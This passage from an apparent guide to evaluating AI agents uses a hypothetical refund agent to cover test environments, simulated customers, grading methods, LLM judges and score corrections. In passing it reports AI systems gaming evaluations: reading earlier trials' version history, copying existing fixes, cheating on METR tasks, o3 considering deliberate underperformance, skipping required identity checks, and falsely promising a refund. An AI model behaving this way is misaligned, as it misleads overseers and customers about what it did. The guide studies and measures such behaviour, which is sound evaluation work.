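The copies should hold no real customers' details. Shi and colleagues had a language model invent plausible records to fit each application's database structure, and imported public datasets where suitable ones existed. The shop can do the same, but invented data tends to be tidy, so someone should add the things that trip up employees, like two customers with the same name or an order split into two parcels. When the shop turns real tickets into tasks, it must also remove personal details from the messages,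 such as phone numbers and descriptions of illnesses.

The environment also needs a fixed date. If the tools use the real date, the correct answer to the first jacket task changes from a refund to a refusal on 29 June, and the agent's score drops even though the agent hasn't changed. The tools and the agent's standing instructions should both take the date from a setting in the harness. Changing the whole machine's clock is riskier because encrypted connections may fail.

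Next, the harness starts the agent with the same scaffold, instructions and model version used in production. The agent needs test credentials with the same permissions it has in production. For example, if it can refund up to $100 without approval, the test account should have the same limit. The agent must not be able to reach the real payment service, the answer key or the grader. Shi and colleagues let their agents work only through the browser, with no direct access to databases, files or the programs that checked the result.

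While the agent works, the harness passes its tool calls to the copied services and returns the results. A copy must reject whatever the real service rejects, such as a refund larger than the payment. If the real payment service limits bursts of requests, the copy should too. Running 50 trials at once may also exceed the model provider's rate limit, which the shop's agent would rarely reach when serving one customer at a time. When that happens, the harness should wait, retry and record that it did so. Once the basic set works, *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay on evaluation infrastructure, recommends making tools fail on purpose or revoking a permission halfway through, to see whether the agent recovers or at least stops safely.

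The harness records every step as it happens. The essay's minimum record includes the versions of the model and scaffold, the tool called and its arguments, the result, the time and cost, and the change each action made to the environment. With the changes saved at each step, an engineer can see which call created a second refund. The tool results matter as much as the calls. In a typical failure, an agent searches for a number, gets an empty list and makes up an answer that looks fine to anyone who reads only the reply.

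When the conversation ends, the harness should wait for unfinished jobs before it captures the final state, because a payment service may queue a refund and process it seconds later. It then compares the database with the starting copy. The "no other change" condition needs a list of exceptions, since systems update login times and log entries automatically.

The grader then needs to score the trial as a pass, a fail or "invalid". A trial is invalid if a fault in the harness spoiled it, such as a crash of the copied ticket system. The shop should decide in advance which faults make a trial invalid, rerun those trials and report how many there were. If engineers look for reasons to discard a trial only after it fails, the score will creep upwards. If the agent caused the crash, for instance by sending hundreds of searches in a minute, the trial counts as a failure.

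Finally, the harness deletes the environment and builds a new one for the next trial. This is safer than undoing the agent's changes one by one, which tends to leave something behind. The reset has to remove files, cached searches, sent emails and the agent's own memory notes.

Maintaining the test environment takes longer than running the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 trials per model, six for each task, which in theory take a day. In practice they take at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious trials. METR first develops the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks to avoid tuning the agent to the tasks whose results it will report. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because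 of infrastructure trouble.

### Live, recorded and simulated services

For each service the agent calls, the shop can use the real one, replay stored responses, or build a substitute that keeps its own records.

| | Live service | Recorded responses | Simulated service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a tool call | The real system acts | The harness returns a stored answer | A test copy works out an answer from its own data |
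| Best use | A few final checks before release | Pages that the agent only reads | Anything the agent changes |
| What it hides | Whether the agent or the service caused a change in the score | What would have followed a request nobody recorded | Rules, delays and faults that nobody copied |

Live services change without warning. One CORE-Bench task became impossible when a dataset's web address stopped working, and tasks on public websites get harder as more sites ask visitors to prove that they are human. Live tests of payments also move real money.

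Recorded responses never change, which makes tests cheap to run and repeatable, but they only cover requests that an earlier agent made. If a new version searches by email address where the old one used a surname, the harness has no response to return. Recordings also don't reflect changes the agent makes during the test. After the agent has refunded the $64, a recorded lookup still shows no refund, so an agent that checks its work might refund the customer again.

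A simulated service avoids both problems but is simpler than the original. Shi and colleagues argue that most test environments have simpler rules and page logic than real business software, which inflates agents' scores. Agents score low on SaaS-Bench, which runs complete applications, but this alone does not prove the point because its tasks are also unusually long. A company that runs its own order system can copy the actual software, which is better than imitating it. It usually cannot copy an outside payment provider's system, so it has to use the provider's test mode or a substitute.

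The shop would do best to combine a recorded policy page, copies of its order and ticket systems, and a payment substitute that can be slow or return errors. Before a release, an employee can make a few purchases with a company card and ask the live agent for refunds.

### How well simulated users match real ones

The customer is the hardest part of the environment to copy. In 2026, two research groups replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people and compared the results.

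In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers made the work easier by volunteering details that people leave out and by staying pleasant when the agent made mistakes. Of people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages when it played the customer.

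In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers can both understate and overstate an agent's success with people. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success from none in five to five in five. On these 18 tasks, the agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants in the customer's role, but the differences were larger at some levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the first gap is probably luck, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may well succeed on the sixth. Luck explains the second gap less well, because the 60% tasks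 were slightly harder than average for the benchmark and a rerun would tend to raise their score.

The model that plays the customer also affects the success rate. With the same agent, success across all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that upgrades its simulated user and its agent together could attribute a gain from one to the other. It should keep the simulated user's model and prompt fixed while it compares versions of the agent.

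An average can also hide large differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Results with simulated customers were also a poorer guide to results with the second group.

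The participants in both studies were playing a part, and none stood to lose $64. Real customers can give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it can't change its mind or leave in annoyance. An agent that asks eight unnecessary questions may pass every such test. In the shop's refusal task, the customer never gets what she wants, so without the instruction to object once and then accept, the conversation might continue until it reached the harness's limit.

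Sometimes the simulated user gets its part wrong. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, reports that the simulated user made errors serious enough to prevent success in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones, compared with 6% in a new telecom section. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, two people with customer service expertise labelled every message from the simulated user in 194 conversations and found such errors in only four. The shop can copy this check by reading two conversations for each task, from different agents.

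Longer instructions give the simulated user more to get wrong. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested simulated customers that had to follow a set sequence of requests. With an ordinary prompt, 137 of 500 conversations failed. Half of the errors were what the paper calls goal drift, in which the simulated user skipped a step, took requests out of order or switched to its fallback too early. A better method cut the failed conversations to 34. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so it caused few, if any, of the failures. In the shop, a simulated customer told to get a refund might drift by accepting a replacement jacket, and the agent would then fail a task it was handling correctly.

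Telling the model to behave more like a person does not reliably make it a more realistic customer. Zhou and colleagues wrote a customer prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from those it achieved with real people. Training may work better. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), small models fine-tuned to imitate real customers produced far more convincing conversations than a larger model that had only a prompt. Yet the four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse than many general ones, perhaps because they could not follow τ-bench's detailed briefs. A test needs a simulated customer that can follow its brief as well as sound like a real customer.

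*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes judging a simulated user partly by whether it supports reliable comparisons between agents. An affordable way to check this, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend, is to run all the tasks with the simulated user, have people play the user in a smaller selection of easy and hard ones, and see whether the same agent performs better in both. The shop could ask employees from outside the engineering team to play the customer in ten or fifteen tasks. It should also compare the reasons for failure, as *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) does by attributing each failed conversation to the agent, the user or the environment. If the customer causes half of the failures with simulated users but hardly any with people, the shop should fix the simulated user before blaming the agent.

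### Scores that moved when the setup changed

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, below the 51% of its predecessor, Opus 4.1. It scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini replaced the benchmark's standard scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The benchmark's team then corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a task with a dead web address, which raised the score to 95%. The change of scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points gained, and the grading and task fixes account for the other 17. Opus 4.1, however, scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold.

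Some of the grading faults arose because the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three were identical, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. A refund grader that stores money as decimal fractions can also reject correct amounts because of rounding, so it should store them in whole cents. Nobody noticed the fault in the team's grader while the best agents scored around 20%, because they seldom got far enough to trigger it. A company should therefore recheck its unsolved tasks whenever a much better model is released.

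The instructions for several of METR's tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. According to Anthropic, Claude models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the stated target did better. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 more, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. METR specialises in such tests and still had to remove or rewrite about a third of its set, so the shop will probably have to rewrite many of its first 50 tasks.

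Leaks between trials inflate scores. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left behind by earlier trials. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found a related problem on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's score fell by much less than the share of answers it had copied, so it could probably have solved most of those problems unaided. Some of the fall may also come from losing access to legitimate documentation.

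If the environment permits cheating, somebody has to decide afterwards how to count it, and that decision can affect the result more than anything else. METR's estimate of the task length GPT-5.6 Sol can manage was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours with them counted as successes, according to a July 2026 report by the technology outlet eWeek. METR considers its tests unreliable at the higher figure.

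Computing resources affect scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Its system gave each container exactly the recommended memory and processing power and shut it down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike could end a trial. Anthropic's engineers ran the benchmark at six settings, from these strict limits to no limits, with the same model, scaffold and tasks.

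Raising resources from the strict limits to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but barely changed the success rate, because most of the trials that had crashed were not on track to succeed anyway. Beyond three times, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost four points because the agent could install large packages and run heavy tests. The score rose by six points from the strictest setting to the most generous, which is often more than the gap between leading models. On SWE-bench, whose problems need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory added only 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten trials each.

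Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher cut-off, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It also recommends being sceptical of leads of under three points on public leaderboards unless the setups match. A refund agent needs little memory, so time limits and slow responses are bigger risks for the shop. Anthropic's engineers have seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model service is slower when it is busy, though they have not measured the effect. The shop can guard against this by alternating trials of the old and new versions, instead of testing one in the morning and the other at night.

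### Signs of a broken task

The cheapest check is to run every reference solution, and a program that does nothing, each time someone changes the environment. The reference solutions must all pass, and the idle program must always fail. The check takes minutes, costs nothing in model fees, and catches expired test accounts, renamed database fields and graders that pass a run in which nothing was done.

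Disagreement between experts takes longer to find. To check for it, two refund employees can independently mark the same ten trajectories as passes or failures. Where they differ, the policy or the success criterion is usually unclear, and the shop has to clarify it before it can count a violation as the agent's failure. Sometimes the shop will find that its employees have been treating customers differently.

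A task that no model ever passes may be broken, particularly now that models are so capable. Anthropic considers zero successes in 100 trials to be most often a sign of a broken task. Fewer trials are weaker evidence, because an agent that can do a task one time in five will fail five trials in a row about a third of the time, but twenty in a row only about 1% of the time. The team can pool trials from several models to collect enough sooner, and should read a few trajectories before it spends money on more trials.

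A task is also suspect when stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones. A stronger model may follow the instructions more exactly than the grader does, or find a solution that the task's author overlooked. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Whether the shop wants its agent to use loopholes is a business decision, which the task should state. With only a few trials of each model, though, the order may have reversed by chance, so a reversal justifies reading the trajectories but not deleting the task.

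After repairing a task, the team has to rerun the older versions of its agent on it, or leave the task out when comparing them with newer versions. Otherwise, the effect of the repair will look like an improvement in the agent.

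## Scoring the outcome and the steps that led to it

Even a well-designed task can produce a misleading score if the grader checks the wrong part of the trial. Evaluators disagree about how much the agent's steps should count alongside the outcome.

### One refund scored four ways

Suppose the shop adds a rule against fraud: before refunding anyone, the agent must send a code to the email address on the account and have the customer repeat it. In one trial of the jacket task, the agent finds the order, reads the policy, checks the payment, refunds $64, tells the customer and closes the ticket, but never sends the code. (The rule and the trials are invented.)

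A final-state check compares the database with the expected one. It finds a single refund of $64, a closed ticket and no other change, so the trial passes. A sequence match compares the agent's tool calls with those of the reference solution. The reference calls now include sending the code, so the trial fails.

Checkpoints give credit for each completed part of the job. If the shop awards one point each for finding the order, confirming the customer's identity, checking the payment, refunding $64 and closing the ticket, the trial earns four out of five, missing only the identity check. A rubric is a written set of criteria that a person or an LLM judge applies to the whole trajectory. If the rubric has one criterion each for identity, policy, honesty and clarity, the trial fails on identity and passes on the other three.

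The table adds two more trials on which the methods disagree.

| Trial | Final state | Sequence match | Checkpoints | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, no identity check | Pass | Fail | 4 of 5 | Fail (identity) |
| Right refund with identity check, but the agent reads the policy before it looks up the order | Pass | Fail | 5 of 5 | Pass |
| All the right calls in the right order, but the payment tool returns an error and the agent says the money is on its way | Fail | Pass | 4 of 5 | Fail (honesty) |

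The sequence match rejects a good refund because the agent read the policy early. It accepts the unpaid refund because it checks only the agent's calls, not what the tools returned. The checkpoints give a possible fraud and the unpaid refund the same score. The rubric gives the right answer each time if the grader notices the missing code and the false promise.

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an agent that verifies a customer's identity but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps engineers see whether a weak agent is improving. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, applies the idea to individual steps. For each step, an LLM judge identifies which subgoals the agent was pursuing, whether they were feasible at that point and whether the agent made progress.

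Partial credit can also hide a serious fault behind several minor successes. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe a tool called AgentPex that prevents this by capping the total:

total = min(lowest score on a critical criterion, weighted average of all scores)

If the shop makes identity a critical criterion, the refund without a code scores 0 instead of 80%.

### Whether to grade the path

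In January 2026, Anthropic advised companies that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. In its experience, tests that require specific tool calls in a set order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect.

Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy on τ²-Bench. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids, and the benchmark expected the agent to refuse. The model instead upgraded the customer's cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flights. Anthropic called this solution legitimate when it announced the model. The model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one. Both solutions followed the policy as written, but both lowered the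 model's score.

However, this example does not really support the advice. τ²-Bench compares the final database and the agent's messages with the expected ones, so Opus failed a check on its outcome. Grading only the outcome would still have failed Opus unless the task's author had listed the changed flight as a second acceptable result. Anthropic's own sample grader for a refund agent also checks steps, requiring the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

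Kirgis and colleagues argue that outcomes alone cannot show whether an agent is fit for use. A pass rate counts harmful and harmless failures the same way, and a correct answer can also hide problems. For example, OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test of its abilities before answering honestly, and its final answer gave no sign of this.

Anthropic objects to requiring agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps, while Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to look for shortcuts and harmful steps. A company can look for harmful steps without prescribing a sequence, so in practice it needs to know how often agents take a harmful step but still reach the correct outcome.

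### Correct outcomes that hide broken rules

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measures this without an LLM judge. Its 47 simulated cases are based on the work of patient advocates, who help patients obtain care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. As the agent takes each action, software checks whether the agent has permission, whether it has evidence for what it says, and whether the action is prohibited. Some required outcomes have several acceptable end states, and agents may take any route that respects the rules.

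In 1,974 trials with 14 models, agents reached all the required outcomes 921 times. In 254 of those trials (28%), they broke at least one rule. They acted without a necessary permission in 164, without evidence in 126 and against a prohibition in 88, with some overlap. When scored on outcomes alone, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81.6% of its trials and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but when they also had to follow all the rules, both succeeded in 52.5%. The true share of rule-breaking may be higher, since the score leaves out 134 rules of conduct that need human judgement.

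Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found more violations on τ-bench. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of successes broke at least one of six requirements covering policy, truthful statements and the customer's wishes. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when a success also had to meet these requirements, and its pass^4 fell from 58% to 24%. Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on outcomes alone but trailed it by 16% to 27% with the requirements included.

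These figures depend on an LLM judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the agents being judged. People reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Some of the violations may result from errors in the benchmark, though, because some airline tasks have a faulty answer key and an agent can pass them only by breaking the policy.

Sharma and colleagues report the highest share, using AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses LLM judges to look for violations. It found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 trajectories (83%) for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect τ²-Bench score. Many of these violations were trivial. Across all the model's trajectories, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. o4-mini never did this, but it skipped a required identity check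 seven times, which would be much more serious for the shop. A count of violations is therefore of little use until someone separates the serious ones from the trivial ones.

### Rules the agent must follow and steps that are merely usual

To decide whether the grader should check a step, the shop can ask whether it would object if the agent skipped that step but every test customer still got the right refund. It would object to a refund without an identity check, a refund above the agent's limit, or a promise of money before the payment tool has confirmed the refund. The grader can ignore whether the agent searched by email address or by name, and whether it read the policy before or after finding the order.

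It is not always clear whether an instruction is compulsory or only advice. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, the agent was told to use a calculator tool but added $248 and $259 itself. The answer was right and the shortcut saved a tool call, but an agent that adds numbers itself may get the next sum wrong. The company has to decide whether the instruction is compulsory and say so in the agent's prompt.

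The grader can then check each compulsory rule as a condition on a particular action. For example, every successful refund must come after a successful identity check for the same customer. A few lines of code can check this in the trajectory, whatever order the agent chose for its other steps. The shop should also make the payment tool reject refunds without an identity check, both in tests and in production, so that the agent can't break the rule.

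The shop can draw up the list using the six kinds of decision in *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026): act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. It then works out when each decision is required. For example, the agent must ask if two orders match the customer's description, and must confirm before an irreversible action. Unnecessary steps still waste money and time, but the shop can track those separately without failing the trial.

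### Four principles for reading trajectories

Code can find only the violations someone has thought of. Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for finding others through what they call log analysis, the systematic study of an agent's inputs, steps and outputs.

1. Decide what the analysis is for. When looking for a rare disaster such as a deleted database, evaluators can check every alarm by hand and should worry mainly about missed cases. When estimating how a behaviour affects success, they need to keep both missed cases and false alarms low.
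2. Check that the record contains what the analysis needs. A judge that has not seen the agent's full instructions cannot tell a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one.
3. Write a rubric and compare its labels with people's. Evaluators start with a broad question, read trajectories, and narrow the question down to definite conditions. They then test the rubric, preferably on trajectories that they did not use to write it.
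4. Relate the labels to the outcomes. Evaluators count how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures, and only then estimate how much it changes the chance of success. They should not claim that it causes success or failure without an experiment.

Suppose the shop runs its full set of tasks five times, for 250 trials, and 190 pass the final-state check. The agent skipped the identity check in 19 of those 190 trials and in 12 of the 60 that failed (invented figures). Only 171 trials passed the final-state check and included the identity check, so requiring both lowers the success rate from 76% to 68%. The agent passed the final-state check in 61% of the trials where it skipped the identity check and in 78% of the others. Skipping the identity check may not have caused the extra failures, because difficult customers could have led to both the skipping and the failures.

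Kirgis and colleagues argue that even well-designed benchmarks need log analysis, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut. People found many of the leaked answers and broken tasks in public benchmarks by reading trajectories, which supports this argument. Once a team knows about a shortcut, however, it can remove the shortcut or write a check for it, and no longer has to look for that one by hand.

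An evaluation has to predict how an agent will behave, and a success may not survive a small change in the scaffold or environment. This is a reason to score the steps, despite the objection that only outcomes matter in the real world and separate tests can cover safety. In the refund without an identity check, the simulated customer was genuine, but a real one might not be. The shop could also catch that fault from the final state by writing a task in which an impostor asks for the money. The case for scoring steps is therefore stronger for dangers nobody has thought of than for known ones. Someone would still have to measure whether unusual paths predict failure.

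The last objection is that log analysis relies on LLM judges, which must themselves be evaluated, and that reading long trajectories is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting over thousands of steps, and that evaluators learn more from close reading than from extra trials. They are right about the cost for short conversations. AgentPex used about nine model calls per trajectory, at an estimated total of $0.019, so the shop could check all 250 trials for under $5. Their reply is less convincing on accuracy, because judges vary a great deal.

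### Code, judges and people as graders

| Grader | Use in the shop | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Refund amount, ticket status, identity check before refund | Fast, cheap, gives the same result every time | Rejects valid variations that its author did not expect |
| LLM judge | Whether the agent explained a refusal clearly | Handles free text and many valid answers | Varies between runs, makes errors that only people can reveal |
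| Person | Unclear cases, labels for testing the judge | Knows the business and its customers | Slow, expensive, sometimes disagrees with colleagues |

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, using LLM judges where necessary, and having people mainly check the other graders. A judge that reads the conversation can't replace a check of the database, because some wrong database entries leave no clear trace in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues used one of AgentPex's judges to predict which trajectories had failed τ²-Bench's own checks. At one of the thresholds they tried, it flagged only 48% of the failed trajectories.

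Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 trajectories of phone agents, and pairs of them agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion. In *MM-ToolSandbox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, three people labelled 100 trajectories and agreed 89.3% of the time.

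Raw agreement flatters graders when nearly all trials deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In MM-ToolSandbox, people passed 44% of the trajectories, so chance agreement was about half, and kappa was 0.78. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people looked for defects in 80 conversations and agreed on 90%. Because defects were rare, chance agreement was 74% and kappa was only 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a defect. A company whose agent usually succeeds should therefore have two people label each trajectory it uses to test a judge.

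### Testing a judge on the company's own trajectories

The shop can test its judge by having refund employees label a sample of trajectories and comparing their labels with the judge's. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends that the labellers not know what the judge decided or what result the engineers hope for. The sample should include passes and failures, every category in the rubric, and cases where the judge was unsure. It should also include trajectories in which the judge found nothing wrong, because otherwise the shop won't find the problems the judge misses.

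Two rates describe the judge's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of successful trials that it passes, and specificity, the share of failed trials that it fails. A useless judge can still have high overall accuracy. If 90% of trials succeed, a judge that passes every trial is 90% accurate but has a specificity of zero.

Suppose the employees pass 50 trajectories and fail 50, and the judge agrees on 45 of the passes and 40 of the failures. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 80%, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 79% to 96% for sensitivity and 67% to 89% for specificity. If the shop deliberately oversampled trajectories that the judge failed, the sensitivity will come out too low unless the shop weights them back to their normal share.

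The judge should also be tested on labels its designers haven't seen. Dubois and colleagues built a judge that detects when agents refuse cybersecurity tasks, and it put 99.0% of 400 samples in the correct one of four categories. After studying the results, they revised one definition and compared the new version with the same labels. The second comparison is weaker evidence because the revision could fit those samples and fail on others.

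Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and allowing the answer "Unknown", so that the judge doesn't have to guess when the trajectory lacks the necessary information. The shop should pass cases marked "Unknown" to an employee, because they are probably harder than average and leaving them out would distort the pass rate. Dubois and colleagues advise asking the judge for an explanation, with supporting passages, before its verdict. Their judge sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, until they clearly marked the start and end of the trajectory. They also advise retesting the judge whenever its model changes.

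A rubric also needs a category for whatever might go wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate, meant to stop faulty versions, flagged none of 100 test conversations in which a person found 23 defects. The LLM judge had detected such problems, writing 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or wrong shopping carts in a set of 220 conversations. But its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, so it lowered the brand voice score in 113 of these cases. The gate didn't use the rubric scores anyway, only crashes and fixed checks. Its failure to flag any conversations was therefore due to how the system was connected, and is little evidence of how well a language model can judge.

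### Recent tests of judges

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues released in 2025, was the first benchmark for judges of agent trajectories. It compared judges' ratings of web agents' work with experts' ratings and found that no judge was best everywhere. Its data also suggest that judges do worse on long trajectories. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of trajectories and 18% to 48% on the longest. Those judges are now old, and length may not be the cause, since longer trajectories may also involve harder tasks. Still, the shop should calculate sensitivity separately for its longest conversations.

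Later tests found better judges, but some wrongly passed failed trajectories much more often than others. MM-ToolSandbox compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people. Claude Sonnet wrongly passed 2 of 56 failed trajectories, a specificity of 96%, while another judge wrongly passed 10, a specificity of 82%. The benchmark uses Sonnet on the grounds that understating success is better than overstating it. A shop deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds would probably make the same choice.

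*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compared two judges with people on 128 trajectories, one rubric criterion at a time. The lenient judge gave an average score of 0.83, while people gave 0.70, and it wrongly accepted 188 criteria. The more balanced judge wrongly accepted 79 and wrongly rejected 69. Errors in such similar numbers nearly cancel out in the average, which makes the overall score look trustworthy, but they do not cancel out when a company compares two versions of its agent.

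### Correcting a judged pass rate

A judge's pass rate combines the successes it recognises with the failures it lets through. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship:

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and a new version of the agent raises the true pass rate from 60% to 70%.

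| | Successes passed | Failures passed | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, true rate 60% | 0.90 × 60% = 54% | 0.20 × 40% = 8% | 62% |
| New version, true rate 70% | 0.90 × 70% = 63% | 0.20 × 30% = 6% | 69% |

Each judged rate is within two points of the true rate, but a true gain of ten points appears as only seven. The judge's errors multiply every difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.70 here.

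Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for LLM judges:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new version, this gives (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.70. The correction removes the bias but magnifies random error, which is also divided by 0.70. Even if the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would need about twice as many trials to match the precision of a perfect grader.

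*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a chance error of two points in the judged rate becomes an error of twenty points in the corrected rate, and the judge needs replacing.

The formula can also return impossible values. With a specificity of 0.80, any judged rate below 20% produces a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, and set negative estimates to zero. This is reasonable when the estimate is slightly below zero by chance, but a clearly negative result means the estimated error rates do not fit the new data. If a judge flags no defects, as the coffee brand's gate did, no correction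 can recover the true number of defects.

The most serious problem for comparisons is that a judge's error rates may differ between versions. Suppose the new version of the refund agent holds longer conversations, and the judge's sensitivity on them is 0.80 instead of 0.90. The true pass rate is still 70%, but the judged rate is now 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 62%. The correction, which still assumes 0.90, gives 60%. The new version therefore seems no better than the old one, although its true pass rate is ten points higher.

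Ameur and colleagues tested the effect in a partly simulated comparison of four agents whose trajectories differed. Correction with a single pair of error rates was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Taking the majority verdict from several calls to the judge does not reliably help, because if the judge is usually wrong about some kind of trajectory, the majority will be wrong about it even more often. A company also cannot assume that different judges make independent mistakes, particularly if they share an underlying model.

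The shop can avoid this problem by having employees label a random sample of each version's trials. It subtracts the judge's pass rate on that sample from the employees' pass rate, then adds the result to the judge's pass rate on all the trials. Suppose the judge passes 62% of 250 trials. In a random sample of 50, the judge passes 32 (64%) and the employees pass 35 (70%). The difference is six points, so the estimated pass rate is 68%. This works even if the judge errs differently on every version, because each version's correction comes from its own trials. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, a more elaborate method of this kind, with people labelling 12% of the trials, had an average error of about two points.

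An audit also shows whether the judge is worth using. If it disagrees with the employees on 9 of the 50 trials, the estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, hardly better than the 13 points from the employees' 50 labels alone. If they disagree on only one trial in twenty, the margin falls to about 8 points. (The sums treat all 250 trials as independent.)

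## Measuring how much results vary from trial to trial

Even with a perfect grader, the refund agent would score differently each time the shop ran its 50 tasks. The shop has to know how large these differences usually are before it can draw any conclusions from a single score.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

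probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so at temperature 0 the software picks that token. The same input should therefore always produce the same output.

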